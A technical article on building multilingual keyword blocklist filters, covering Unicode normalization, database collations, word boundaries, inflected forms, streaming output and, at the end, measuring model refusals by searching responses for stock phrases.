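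Normalizing can also bring back capitals. Unicode has a single character for the unit megahertz, ㎒ (U+3392). Case folding leaves it alone, because the symbol has no lower-case form, and NFKC then turns it into "MHz". The program has to fold once more to get "mhz". The Unicode Consortium therefore defines a comparison that ignores both case and compatibility differences with two rounds of folding and normalization:

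NFKD(toCasefold(NFKD(toCasefold(NFD(X)))))

Two strings match if this formula gives the same result for both.

A tutorial from Aoyama Gakuin University describes a username system that converted names in raised capitals to ordinary capitals, and changed them to lowercase only when the conversion ran again. As a result, one user could take over another's account. A keyword filter with the same flaw would miss some blocked words if the blocklist had been converted twice and the message once. A developer can check for the flaw by converting text that has already been converted, which should leave it unchanged.

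Unicode's NFKC_Casefold avoids repeated rounds of normalization and case folding by using a table that gives the final result for each character. It also deletes characters that Unicode classes as default-ignorable, mostly invisible ones such as the soft hyphen, the zero-width space and the zero-width non-joiner. The last step is to apply NFC. For usernames and other identifiers, the Unicode Consortium says two strings match if toNFKC_Casefold(NFD(X)) gives the same result for both. The initial NFD matters only in rare cases involving a Greek mark.

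The table below shows how to build a matching key for three harmless strings. The third is the word for "Uzbek" in capitals, typed with a curly quotation mark (U+2018).

| Step | Radio frequency | Japanese "guide" | Uzbek "Uzbek" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 ㎒ | ｶﾞｲﾄﾞ | O‘ZBEK |
| 1. Apply NFD | 5 ㎒ | ｶﾞｲﾄﾞ | O‘ZBEK |
| 2. Replace each character using the NFKC_Casefold table | 5 mhz | カ + U+3099, イ, ト + U+3099 | o‘zbek |
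| 3. Apply NFC | 5 mhz | ガイド | o‘zbek |
| 4. Convert apostrophes with the filter's own rule | 5 mhz | ガイド | o'zbek |

In step 3, NFC joins U+3099, the combining mark for a voiced consonant, to the letter before it. The rule in step 4 comes last because the earlier steps reduce the number of apostrophes it must cover. If such a rule deletes characters, the program should apply NFC again, since the deletion may bring a letter next to a mark that it combines with.

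Python's standard library has the separate operations but not the combined table. Applying NFKC, then casefold(), then NFKC again gives the same key as the table for most text, but doesn't remove the invisible characters.

Even the full NFKC_Casefold uses the default case foldings, so it still misses Turkish words in capitals. Its treatment of invisible characters may also change between Unicode versions, except in strings made only of characters allowed in identifiers. After a library upgrade, the filter should rebuild the stored keys from the original blocklist.

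Neither NFKC_Casefold nor the string-matching rules in W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* were designed for filtering messages. The W3C rules are mainly for formal languages such as document formats. A Unicode Consortium report on search terms is closer to what a filter needs. It combines canonical normalization with optional conversions that the developer selects, and warns that these conversions may not all suit the same context.

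### Merging words that should stay apart

Each additional conversion makes more spellings match, and some of these will be different words. For example, removing accents, usually by applying NFD and deleting the combining marks, makes "café" match "cafe". In Spanish, it also turns *año* (year) into *ano* (anus). If the blocklist contains *ano*, the filter will flag "Feliz año nuevo" (Happy New Year). In Portuguese, *ano* is the word for year, so a Spanish blocklist containing it will produce the same false alarm on Portuguese text even without removing accents.

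Removing accents turns German *schön* (beautiful) into *schon* (already), a very common word. It also doesn't produce *schoen*, the spelling Germans usually use when they can't type ö. The method treats similar letters differently, too. Polish ł and Danish ø have no decomposition, so they stay as they are, while ó and å lose their marks.

Outside the Latin alphabet, a rule that strips accents may delete marks that serve other purposes. In Japanese, deleting the voicing marks turns ガイド (guide) into カイト (kite). In Hindi, deleting all nonspacing marks removes some of the vowels. It's safer to keep the marks in the main lookup key and add an unaccented copy of an entry only if that spelling isn't an ordinary word in any language the service supports. Even then, some databases ignore accents when they compare strings, so they may still match the two spellings.

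NFKC can also erase meaningful distinctions, turning 10⁵ into 105 and ™ into TM. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC or NFKD blindly to arbitrary text and compares them to case mappings, which help identify the core meaning but may change too much. As with case folding, a filter can limit this loss by keeping the original message alongside the key.

Converting text to another script can merge letters too. Uroman, a program that converts many scripts to basic Latin letters, turns Turkish ı and i both into i, and Azerbaijani ə and e both into e. Zhang trained language software on text converted with uroman and, separately, with a script designed for Turkic languages that keeps these letters apart. The uroman text had 1.91 million distinct sequences of two to five characters, and the other had 2.69 million. But software trained on either version recognized names equally well,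 with an average F1 of about 0.82.

Zhang's software could use the surrounding words to tell merged words apart, but a blocklist lookup has only the key. This result therefore doesn't mean that a keyword filter could safely use uroman, because the harmless *sıkı* would always match the vulgar *siki*.

### Soft and hard normalization

Lowry-Duda and colleagues normalized the text of their library books in two ways. Soft normalization applies NFC and cleans up spaces, and they applied it to all the text they published. Hard normalization applies NFKC and also simplifies punctuation and line breaks. They used it only on temporary copies, for instance to find duplicate pages. The table compares both with NFKC_Casefold.

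| Feature of the text | Soft | Hard | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two encodings of é | become equal | become equal | become equal |
| Ligatures, full-width letters, superscripts | kept | converted to ordinary characters | converted to ordinary characters |
| Capitals | kept | kept | folded |
| Accents | kept | kept | kept |
| Curly quotation marks | kept | converted to straight ones | kept |
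| En and em dashes | kept | converted to hyphens | kept |
| No-break space | converted to ordinary space | converted to ordinary space | converted to ordinary space |
| Line breaks | kept | converted to spaces | kept |
| Soft hyphen | kept | removed | removed |
| Zero-width space | removed | removed | removed |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | kept | kept | removed |

Hard normalization helps with blocklists of phrases, because a line break in the middle of a phrase no longer prevents a match. But a filter that uses it still needs case folding. Hard normalization also leaves U+02BB out of its list of quotation marks, so an Uzbek word with the correct letter oʻ wouldn't match the same word typed with a straight apostrophe.

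All three remove the zero-width space, which some Thai and Khmer text uses to mark possible word breaks. A filter that relies on these marks has to split the text into words before it removes them.

The developer has to decide whether to keep the joiners in the key. Lowry-Duda and colleagues kept them because they can carry meaning in Arabic, Persian and Indic scripts, but they were trying to preserve books, and a filter has a different purpose. Persian writers often leave out the non-joiner, so removing it from the key will usually prevent more misses than it causes false alarms. The developer can then check the Persian entries for collisions like the one between "a letter" and "names of".

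Speed is unlikely to matter when choosing a normalization method. Soft normalization took about 0.17 seconds per book on a single processor core, and chat messages are far shorter.

### Look-alike characters

Some characters, including several Latin and Cyrillic letters, look alike but aren't equivalent, and NFKC leaves most such pairs unchanged. To detect them, Unicode Technical Standard 39 (*Unicode Security Mechanisms*) defines a "skeleton". For ordinary left-to-right text, a program applies NFD, removes default-ignorable characters, replaces each remaining character with a standard one of similar shape and applies NFD again. Strings with the same skeleton count as confusable. The Unicode Consortium warns that this test can be overly inclusive, so it is better to review matches than to block them automatically. The skeleton also can't simply replace the matching key, because it converts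 some characters differently from NFKC. The developer paultendo counts 31 of these in *confusable detection without nfkc*. One is the long s (ſ) of old books, which becomes f in the skeleton and s under NFKC.

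## Collation and lookups in a stored blocklist

A filter that holds its blocklist in memory usually compares matching keys code point by code point. If the blocklist is stored in a database, the database compares the keys using a collation, a set of rules for ordering and matching strings. *Unicode Collation Algorithm* (Whistler and Scherer, 2023), published as Unicode Technical Standard 10, specifies the general method for comparing two Unicode strings. The collation affects which strings count as equal, and therefore whether a lookup finds a match.

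### Comparison levels and sort keys

The algorithm gives characters weights at three main levels. The primary weight stands for the base letter, the secondary weight for accents, and the tertiary weight for case and similar variants. A program can build a sort key for a string by writing out all its primary weights, then the secondary ones, then the tertiary ones. The table shows simplified keys with made-up weights, in which a base letter's weight is its place in the alphabet and an acute accent or a capital has a weight of 1.

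| Word | Base letters | Accents | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| cafe | 3 1 6 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| café | 3 1 6 5 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| CAFÉ | 3 1 6 5 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

The developer chooses how much of the key to compare. If the comparison stops after the base letters, "cafe", "café" and "CAFÉ" are all equal. If it includes accents, "café" still equals "CAFÉ" but not "cafe". If it also includes case, all three words are different. Some software can also compare base letters and case while skipping accents, which makes "cafe" equal to "café" but not to "CAFÉ".

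"Case-insensitive" comparison usually stops after the second level, which ignores more than case. In the default table, the Japanese characters あ and ア, which write the same sound in two scripts, differ only at the third level, so they are treated as equal too. Stopping after the first level also ignores most combining marks, so it merges the Japanese words for "guide" and "kite", just as deleting the voicing marks does.

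PostgreSQL's *Collation Support* describes a further option that ignores punctuation. It makes "e-mail" equal to "email", which may be useful in a filter. But it also ignores spaces, so "now here" equals "nowhere".

### Tailoring for a language

The default table can't suit every language because languages that share a script may sort the same letters differently, as ICU's *Collation Customization* explains. ICU is the Unicode Consortium's software library for handling text in different languages. A tailoring changes the default order for one language. The Consortium publishes tailorings in its Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), and many programs use them.

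A tailoring can make a character a separate base letter or a variant of another letter. The table shows which pairs are equal when a program compares only base letters.

| Pair | Default and German | Swedish | Danish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / ä | same | different | different | same |
| å / aa | different | different | same | different |
| y / ü | different | same | same | different |
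| i / I | same | same | same | different |

Standard German sorting treats ä as an accented a, while German phone books treat it as *ae*. Swedish sorts ä as a separate letter after z. The Turkish collation rules in a data file from IBM (2015) separate dotted from dotless i, as the Turkish case rules do.

The Unicode Consortium's Danish rules treat *aa* as a variant of å at the third level, the same kind of difference as between å and Å. This lets a listed Danish word match its older spelling, such as *faa* for *få* (get). The rule also affects names in which *aa* is unrelated to å. In the Unicode Consortium's *Create second collation for Norwegian that doesn't treat aa as å*, a user asks for a way around the same rule in Norwegian and gives the German city Aachen as an example. The workaround was to sort the name as if it were written "A'achen". A filter can't rely on this workaround because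 people typing the name in a message won't add the extra character.

A collation tailored to one language can also match a word from another language to an unrelated word. Danish and Swedish treat ü as a variant of y, so a base-letter comparison under either collation makes the German word *für* (for) equal to the Danish *fyr* (guy). A database column normally has one collation, but a chat service may receive messages in dozens of languages.

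### Sorting and searching

A collation used for sorting must put even "café" and "CAFÉ" in a fixed order, whereas one used for searching often has to ignore the difference between them. CLDR therefore has separate "standard" and "search" types for some languages. The Danish search type reuses the standard rules but drops the instruction to put capitals first, because the order of capitals and lowercase letters doesn't matter when looking for a match. For languages without their own search type, such as Greek, the software falls back to a general one.

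The two types can differ on which letters count as the same. In version 38 of the Unicode Consortium's Swedish data, the default sorting rules treated w as a separate letter, following a change in Swedish dictionaries. The search type still imported older rules, in which w was a variant of v. A base-letter search would therefore have matched English "wet" with Swedish *vet* (knows). In a later version, the Unicode Consortium moved the older rules to a type named "traditional".

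### One blocklist under four collations

PostgreSQL's predefined collations are deterministic, so two strings are equal only if they consist of the same bytes, although language rules still determine the sorting order. A developer who wants looser matching has to create a nondeterministic collation and choose a comparison level. MySQL 8.0, by contrast, made utf8mb4_0900_ai_ci the default, where "ai" stands for accent-insensitive and "ci" for case-insensitive. SQL Server uses similar abbreviations in its collation names. The same query on the same table can therefore match only exact spellings in one database and many variants in another.

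The next table applies the comparison levels and the Turkish tailoring to five blocklist entries. The case-insensitive columns compare base letters and accents, and the accent-insensitive column compares base letters only.

| Entry / word in message | Binary | Case-insensitive, default rules | Case- and accent-insensitive, default rules | Case-insensitive, Turkish rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill / KILL | no match | match | match | no match |
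| café / cafe | no match | no match | match | no match |
| ano / año | no match | no match | match | no match |
| siki / SIKI | no match | match | match | no match |
| silah / SİLAH | no match | no match | match | match |

Only the Turkish collation both passes the harmless *sıkı* in capitals and catches *silah* (weapon), but it misses KILL. The accent-insensitive collation catches every harmful word in the table but also flags the harmless *año*. A Spanish tailoring would avoid this error because it treats ñ as a separate letter.

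Some databases offer a compromise for Turkish. Sybase's *Alternative Turkish collation 1254TRKALT* describes a collation that differs from the ordinary Turkish one only in treating dotted and dotless i as equal. Sybase acknowledges that this is wrong for Turkish users. A filter using it would catch KILL again, but it would flag *sıkı* even in lower case.

In MySQL's *Inconsistence in Danish collations* (2008), a user showed that æ equalled ä under utf8_danish_ci but not under latin1_danish_ci. A member of MySQL's staff replied that collations with similar names sometimes have slightly different rules. A developer who converted an old blocklist from one collation to the other could have changed what it matched without editing any entries.

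A query that converts case can depend on language even if it compares strings byte by byte. PostgreSQL's lower() converts case according to the collation of its input, so a query that compares lower(entry) with lower(word) can miss KILL under a Turkish collation. Under the C collation, lower() converts only the letters A to Z, as PHP's current strtolower() does.

A looser collation doesn't replace normalization either. Under a nondeterministic collation, PostgreSQL treats both encodings of á as equal at every level. But if a letter has two accents, their order can matter unless full normalization is on. The PostgreSQL documentation gives the example of an e with a circumflex and a dot below, the letter in *Việt*. Locales for languages that need full normalization usually turn it on, but a collation that uses the default rules for all languages may not. Nondeterministic collations are also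 slower, and in version 17 they don't support pattern matching, which a filter needs to find a phrase inside a longer message.

### Searching a list in the wrong order

Collation can also make a lookup fail even when the word and the entry are identical. Binary search finds a word in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain it and repeating. If the program sorted the list by one set of rules and searches it by another, it may discard the half that contains the word.

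A list holds five harmless German words in German alphabetical order: *ähnlich* (similar), *bald* (soon), *gern* (gladly), *oft* (often), *zahm* (tame). A program runs a binary search on the list by code point, which puts ä after z. When two entries are left, it compares the earlier one first.

| Word sought | Entries compared, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gern | gern | found |
| oft | gern, oft | found |
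| zahm | gern, oft, zahm | found |
| ähnlich | gern, oft, zahm | missed |
| bald | gern, ähnlich | missed |

The search for *ähnlich* moves right at every step because the program places ä after g, o and z, but the word is at the far left of the list. The search for *bald* also fails, because the program compares it with its neighbour *ähnlich*, places *bald* before it and finds nothing further left. A lookup can therefore miss a word without accents because another entry has one.

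This could happen if a database exports its blocklist in German order and a Python script searches the file with the standard bisect module, which compares strings by code point. The script would miss the same two words. A test that looked up only *gern*, *oft* and *zahm* would pass.

### When an upgrade reorders an index

Database indexes have the same problem. A B-tree index keeps entries in sorted order so the database can find an entry without reading the whole table. If the collation changes after the database has built the index, the stored order may no longer match the order the new collation requires. This can corrupt the index, according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Collations* page. Old entries remain in the old order while the database places new ones by the new rules, as *the doom that came to postgresql when collations change* explains.

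Many PostgreSQL databases use collations from the operating system's GNU C library (glibc). Version 2.28, released in 2018, changed the order of many strings in all locales. Postgres Weekly's *Beware of your next glibc upgrade* calls the scale of the change unprecedented in recent times, because the maintainers had mostly corrected locales one by one since 2000. For version 2.28, they merged a large update to bring the locale data closer to the standard.

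A collation's rules can change while its name stays the same. GitLab's *Database index corruption caused by a change in postgres collation* reports that several installations of its software-development platform had corrupted indexes after their databases were moved to a new operating system. Queries returned incorrect results, and the databases may have failed to block duplicate entries. Such a change can happen without a deliberate database upgrade. GitLab's *Upgrading operating systems for PostgreSQL* also recommends checking compatibility after copying binary database files to another server or updating a container image, a packaged copy of software and its libraries.

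In a blocklist, the database would be unable to find a listed word through its index, even though anyone reading the table could see the word. PostgreSQL tests equality byte by byte, but this doesn't prevent the fault because the index still follows the locale's sort order. The fault may go unnoticed while the list is short, since PostgreSQL often reads a small table in full instead of using the index. The GitLab reports show that such index failures occur in practice, but they concern ordinary application data and give no failure rate for language model filters.

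An administrator can check whether an upgrade changed the sort order. In Postgres Pro's *glibc updarte 2.31 to 2.38*, Joe Conway, a PostgreSQL contributor, suggests sorting each indexed text column, joining the results and computing a checksum before and after the upgrade. If the checksums differ, the administrator should rebuild the index before anyone modifies the table. Conway notes that every major glibc version could change the order of some strings.

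Replacing glibc with another library doesn't stop collation changes. The Unicode Consortium (2026) lists them among the updates in ICU 79, which moves to Unicode 18. Giving each set of rules its own name can limit the damage. Kajiyama's *Proposal for Unicode 17 Support* would add a new family of collations to MySQL and leave the existing one alone. The existing family follows version 9.0 of the *Unicode Collation Algorithm* (Davis, Whistler and Scherer, 2016). Existing indexes would stay valid, but each table would keep the outdated rules until someone converted it.

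### Storing the matching key

A safer design takes the language rules out of the database comparison. The application converts each blocklist entry to a matching key, for instance with NFKC_Casefold and its own rules for apostrophes, and stores the key beside the original entry. It converts each word of a message with the same function, and the database compares the keys byte by byte.

In PostgreSQL, the key column can use the C collation, which sorts by byte values and stays the same across versions for a given encoding. A similar built-in collation, pg_c_utf8, is stable only within a major version. An index on the C column doesn't depend on glibc's language data, so an operating-system upgrade can't put its entries out of order. If the program loads the keys into memory instead, it can use a hash table, which finds exact matches without relying on sort order.

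A collation sort key would be a poor choice for the stored key. Scherer, in *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)*, notes that the numeric weights change with every version of the default table, even though the order of existing characters rarely does. After an upgrade, the program would compare a word's new weights with the old ones in the database.

The drawback of storing a matching key is that the database no longer applies any language's equivalences. The Danish entry *få* stops matching *faa*, and *silah* stops matching SİLAH unless the application applies the Turkish case rules. The developer can restore the useful matches by storing several keys for an entry, such as both *få* and *faa*. This takes more work, and someone who knows the language has to choose the variants, but it avoids unwanted matches such as *für* with *fyr*, which a Danish collation can produce.

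## Word boundaries and inflected forms

A filter can match blocklist entries as substrings or as whole words. Substring matching finds an entry anywhere in a message, even inside a longer word, so it tends to cause false alarms. Whole-word matching finds an entry only where it appears as a separate word, so it tends to miss inflected forms and compounds.

### Substrings and whole words

In 1996, the internet provider AOL blocked users in the English town of Scunthorpe because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell a vulgar word. People now call this kind of false alarm the Scunthorpe problem. According to Language Log's *Taboo toponymy*, substring searches work "much more dangerously" than whole-word searches. The problem recurred in 2020, when Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the British prime minister, out of the site's trending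 topics. Misspellings of his name trended instead, according to Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*.

In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used whole-word matching to find toxic words that translation software had added when translating English sentences. An entry matched only if it had a space, punctuation or the edge of the sentence on each side, so "ass" did not match "bass" or "assistant". Native speakers then checked the flagged sentences. False alarms made up less than 1% of them in Catalan, French, Spanish and Basque, but 35.8% in Western Persian and 59.2% in simplified Chinese (29 of only 49 sentences). These false alarms came from entries that also have a harmless meaning, and whole-word matching can't tell which meaning is intended.

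Removing a few bad entries can therefore help more than changing the matching method. *MuTox* (2024), a study of toxic speech, tested individual entries from the same family of lists. Only 59 of the 110 English entries it detected had a precision above 0.4, and mild insults such as "stupid" and "fool" were among the least precise.

### Unicode's word boundaries

Unicode Standard Annex 29 gives default rules for dividing text into words. A program goes through the rules in order at each position between two characters, and the first rule that applies decides whether there is a boundary. The main rules work as follows:

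- Two neighbouring letters stay together, as do digits and letters in "3a".
- An apostrophe between two letters doesn't break a word, so "can't" is one word.
- A hyphen does break a word, so a search for "box" finds it in "out-of-the-box".
- If no other rule applies, there is a boundary.

A whole-word search accepts a match only if there is a word boundary on both sides. The Unicode Consortium describes its rules for placing these boundaries as a workable default that developers can adapt. The default rules treat the French *l'arme* (the weapon) as one word, so a whole-word search for *arme* misses it. An optional rule for French and Italian adds a boundary between an apostrophe and a vowel.

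### Languages without spaces

Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Khmer don't put spaces between words. The default word-boundary rules put a boundary around every Chinese character, so a whole-word search works like a substring search. If the blocklist contains 大麻 (cannabis), the filter also flags 大麻烦 (big trouble), which consists of 大 (big) and 麻烦 (trouble). In Japanese, a substring search for 京都 (Kyoto) also matches 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis).

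Finding word boundaries reliably in these languages requires a dictionary or a trained segmenter, a model that has learned from text already divided into words. Unicode String's *Unicode.String.DictionaryBreak* describes ICU's dictionary method for Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese. At each position, the program finds every dictionary word that could start there. If there is only one, it accepts that word; if there are several, it looks ahead three words and prefers the one that lets it divide the following text into dictionary words too.

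Some strings have more than one valid division. Thai ตากลม can be ตา + กลม (round eyes) or ตาก + ลม (exposed to the wind), and all four parts are dictionary words. A trained segmenter can use the surrounding words to choose the likelier reading, but if it chooses wrongly, it may split a listed word so that the filter misses it.

### Regular expressions in ASCII and Unicode modes

Many filters find word boundaries with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. In this notation, \w matches one word character, and \b matches a position between a word character and something else. In ASCII mode, the word characters are the unaccented letters A to Z in both cases, the digits and the underscore. Unicode mode adds letters and digits from other scripts. Python uses Unicode mode for ordinary text by default, while JavaScript uses the ASCII definition.

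The table shows what Python finds when each entry has \b on both sides.

| Entry | Text | Should it match? | ASCII mode | Unicode mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ano (anus) | océano (Spanish, "ocean") | no | match | no match |
| şiddet (violence) | şiddet (Turkish) | yes | no match | match |
| Chicago | 去Chicago玩 (Chinese, "visit Chicago for fun") | yes | match | no match |
| कम (less) | कमी (Hindi, "shortage") | no | no match | match |
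| कमी (shortage) | कमी (Hindi) | yes | no match | no match |

In ASCII mode, a regular expression treats é as a non-word character, so a whole-word search for "ano" matches the end of *océano*. It also finds no word boundary between a space and ş, because it treats both as non-word characters. Unicode mode fixes both errors, but it counts Chinese characters as word characters, so it finds no boundary between "Chicago" and Chinese text directly beside it.

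The Hindi errors arise because Python's \w does not match most combining marks, including many vowel signs. nlmiles (2007) reported that a search for words in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, split them into small pieces. In a later Python bug report, a user searched for words starting with a particular vowel and got five matches each in Tamil and Devanagari instead of the expected two. Storchaka (2017), in *\b reports false-positives in Indic strings involving combining marks*, called this a known issue and suggested the separate regex module. The same flaw affects decomposed European text. Terry, in *Unicode regex and Hindi language*, quotes another user's test in which \w+ matched all of "Löwis" when ö was one code point but only "Lo" when it was two.

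Costa-jussà and colleagues left out 27 languages because splitting at non-word characters didn't separate the words properly. These included Thai, Lao and Khmer, which don't put spaces between words, but also Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, which do. The researchers don't explain why splitting failed for the second group, but it likely treated vowel signs as non-word characters and broke words apart at them.

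### The Uzbek apostrophe

The Uzbek letters oʻ and gʻ include an apostrophe-like sign that many programs treat as punctuation. In *UzbekTagger*, Sharipov, Kuriyozov and colleagues (2023) give the example "O'qituvchi gapirdi" (the teacher spoke), which tokenizers (programs that split text into words) divided into "O", "qituvchi" and "gapirdi". A filter that splits text this way will miss listed words containing oʻ or gʻ.

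The result depends on which of the apostrophe variants the writer typed.

| Spelling of "Uzbek" | Unicode's default rules | Python's \w+ in Unicode mode |
|---|---|---|
| oʻzbek, with U+02BB | one word | one word |
| o'zbek, with a straight apostrophe | one word | two words |
| o’zbek, with a curly quotation mark | one word | two words |
| o`zbek, with a backtick | two words | two words |

Sharipov and colleagues replaced every apostrophe-like sign after o or g with the correct character before splitting the text. A filter that converts all such signs to straight apostrophes, as Zhang did, can't use \w+ to find words, because \w+ stops at a straight apostrophe.

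### One Turkish noun in ten forms

Even with correct boundaries, a listed word may appear in a form that isn't on the list. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) notes that Turkish builds words by adding suffixes, so the single word *gideceksin* means "you will go". Finnish nouns have about 2,000 forms and verbs about 12,000, according to *Error-tolerant Finite State Recognition with Applications to Morphological Analysis and Spelling Correction*. Most of these forms are rare, but a blocklist with only the dictionary form still misses many common ones.

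The table compares three methods for the Turkish noun *kanat* (wing). Exact matching requires the whole word to equal the entry, and prefix matching requires the word to begin with it. Stem matching removes known suffixes and compares the rest with both *kanat* and *kanad*, because the t becomes d before a vowel.

| Form | Meaning | Exact | Prefix | Stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kanat | wing | yes | yes | yes |
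| kanatlar | wings | no | yes | yes |
| kanadı | the wing (as object) | no | no | yes |
| kanada | to the wing | no | no | yes |
| kanatta | on the wing | no | yes | yes |
| kanattan | from the wing | no | yes | yes |
| kanadın | of the wing | no | no | yes |
| kanadım | my wing | no | no | yes |
| kanatlarımız | our wings | no | yes | yes |
| kanadımızdan | from our wing | no | no | yes |
| **Forms caught** | | **1 of 10** | **5 of 10** | **10 of 10** |

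All three methods also catch unrelated words. *Kanat* can also be a command meaning "make it bleed", and even exact matching flags it. Prefix matching adds other forms of that verb, such as *kanatıyor* (it is making it bleed). Shortening the prefix to *kana* would catch all ten forms of "wing", but also *kanal* (canal) and *kanarya* (canary). Stem matching avoids those two but flags *kanadı* in its other meaning, "it bled", and *Kanada* (Canada) once the filter has lower-cased it. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the translation project that produced Costa-jussà and colleagues' word lists, acknowledges that lower-casing prevents its detectors from separating words that differ only in an initial capital.

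Arabic adds letters to the start of a word as well as the end. A substring search for كتاب (book) matches وبكتابهم (and with their book), but a prefix search doesn't. The plural كتب (books) drops a letter from the middle, so even a substring search for the singular misses it.

### Compounds, mixed languages and romanized text

German writes compounds as one word, so a whole-word search for *Waffe* (weapon) misses *Waffenhändler* (arms dealer). A substring search finds it, but a substring search for "sex" also flags *Staatsexamen* (state examination), where a linking s joins *Staat* to *Examen*. *A Morphology-System and Part-of-Speech Tagger for German* describes a program that splits compounds by looking for the longest known word from the right. In *Staatsexamen* it would find *Examen* first, leaving *Staats*, and neither part contains "sex".

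Word boundaries can be hard to detect in sentences that mix languages. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of the Korean sentence 나는 Chicago에 산다 (I live in Chicago), in which 에 means "in". Unicode's default rules treat "Chicago에" as one word, but a developer can add a boundary wherever the script changes. This doesn't help when both languages use the same script. An English blocklist containing "die" would flag a large share of German sentences, because *die* is a German word for "the".

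Many people write Hindi in Latin letters without a fixed spelling. नहीं (no) may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi", and a Devanagari blocklist matches none of them. Adding Latin spellings to the list creates false matches with English, since Hindi *main* (I) is spelled the same as English "main". Converting the text to Devanagari first avoids storing every spelling, but the program has to identify which words in Latin letters are Hindi.

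### Comparing the remedies

Four methods can help a filter catch more forms of a listed word.

| Method | Recall | False alarms | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemming: remove suffixes by rule | high if the rules cover sound changes | unrelated words can share a stem | suffix rules for each language |
| Lemmatization: find the dictionary form | high for words the program knows | fewer if the program uses the sentence | a dictionary or trained model for each language |
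| Fuzzy matching: allow a few different letters | good for typing errors, poor for long suffixes | many for short words | little, apart from choosing the limit |
| Listing all forms | high if the list is complete | few, except for words with two meanings | new forms for every new entry |

Stemming ignores the sentence, so it always gives *kanadı* the same stem. *Context Aware Lemmatization and Morphological Tagging Method in Turkish* (2025) explains that a lemmatizer that uses context can give a word different roots in different sentences. In *Turkish Text Retrieval Experiments Using Lemur Toolkit* (2014), stemming improved document search by up to 20%, and a stemmer based on a lemmatizer did best. But a search engine can rank a wrong match low, whereas a filter blocks the message.

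Without context, even a good morphological analyzer can return several possible analyses for one word. *CKMorph* (2021), a program for Central Kurdish, included the intended analysis for 95.9% of test words but produced an average of 3.1 analyses per word. It analyzed the name Dina as "in religion". A filter that flags a word whenever any analysis matches the blocklist catches more blocked terms but also raises more false alarms.

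Fuzzy matching handles inflection worst of the four methods. Allowing one changed, added or missing letter catches only one of the ten forms of *kanat*, the dictionary form. It also flags *sanat* (art), *kanıt* (evidence) and *kanal*. Allowing two such differences catches only four forms and flags even more unrelated words.

Listing every form of a word is practical in languages where words have few forms. The German program's dictionary of 21,500 words corresponds to about 100,000 forms, fewer than five per word. *Navigating multilingual news collections using automatically extracted information* generates variants of each name by adding suffixes from lists, so that Estonian *Londonit* matches London. For speech, *Induced Inflection-Set Keyword Search in Speech* (2019) tested the effects of generating too few and too many forms. UniMorph, a database of inflected words, gave the best overall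 results.

Costa-jussà and colleagues provide more direct evidence for toxicity lists. Native speakers read up to 300 unflagged sentences per language and looked for forms of listed words that the lists lacked. They found such forms in 2.9% of the French sentences and 2.5% of the Basque ones, but in none of the Spanish, Persian or Kinyarwanda ones. These are shares of all unflagged sentences, most of them harmless, so they don't measure the lists' recall. The lists also included several forms of some entries, and the sentences came from templates, which limits the forms that could occur.

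For a short blocklist, generating the common forms in advance and having a speaker check them is probably the best start, even in Turkish. The developer can see which forms are spelled the same as other words, and the filter still only has to look words up in a list. A lemmatizer becomes more useful as the list grows, if a good one exists for the language.

### Matching text as it streams

Chat products often display a response while the model is still writing it. A filter that must stop listed words from appearing therefore has to hold back any text that could be the beginning of a match. If the entry is "café" and the filter has received "Stay ca", it can release "Stay " but must hold "ca". If "lm" arrives next, it can release "calm". With substring matching, the text the filter has to hold back is always shorter than its longest entry.

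Whole-word matching takes longer because the filter must also find where the word ends. In English, the next space usually marks the end. After an apostrophe, the filter needs one more character, because under Unicode's rules the word continues if a letter follows and ends if a space does. Stem matching also has to wait for the whole word, since further suffixes may change the analysis.

In languages that don't put spaces between words, later text can change where an earlier word ends. In Chinese, 大麻 means "cannabis" but 大麻烦 means "big trouble", so a filter that reads a response as it is generated can't tell which is meant until it sees whether 烦 follows. ICU's method for Thai may need three more words before it settles one boundary. Waiting for a space would delay the text further, because Thai uses spaces mainly between phrases and sentences. A developer who limits the filter to a shorter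 wait has to accept more wrong boundaries, or use substring matching and accept its false alarms.

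## Detecting refusals by their wording

When an evaluation counts refusals by searching responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", missed phrases lower the measured refusal rate and false matches raise it, usually without any sign of an error.

### Where phrase lists come from

Researchers often extend an earlier list. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied when models that read both text and images should refuse. They took their keyword matching from a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues on attacks against safety-trained models and added phrases they had seen in newer models, such as "I'm unable to" and "I am not allowed to", bringing the list to 17 phrases. They argue that these phrases are reliable markers because safety training gives models standard ways of wording a refusal.

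Other studies use shorter lists or more flexible patterns. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek et al., 2026) searches for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and also counts any response under 50 characters as a refusal. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) asks models whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and detects refusals with regular expressions. One matches "cannot", "can't" or "unable to" before "help", "assist" or "provide", and another matches advice to consult a professional.

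The table applies the three methods to six made-up responses.

| Response | Refusal? | Three phrases and length rule | 17 phrases | Regular expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can't assist with that request. | yes | flagged | missed | flagged |
| I'm unable to share details of another customer's order. | yes | missed | flagged | missed |
| This request falls outside what the service allows. | yes | missed | missed | missed |
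| I'm sorry to hear that you slept badly. Try going to bed earlier. | no | passed | flagged | passed |
| As an example, the number 12 can be divided by 2, 3, 4 and 6. | no | passed | flagged | passed |
| I cannot recommend this cookbook highly enough, especially for soups. | no | flagged | flagged | flagged |

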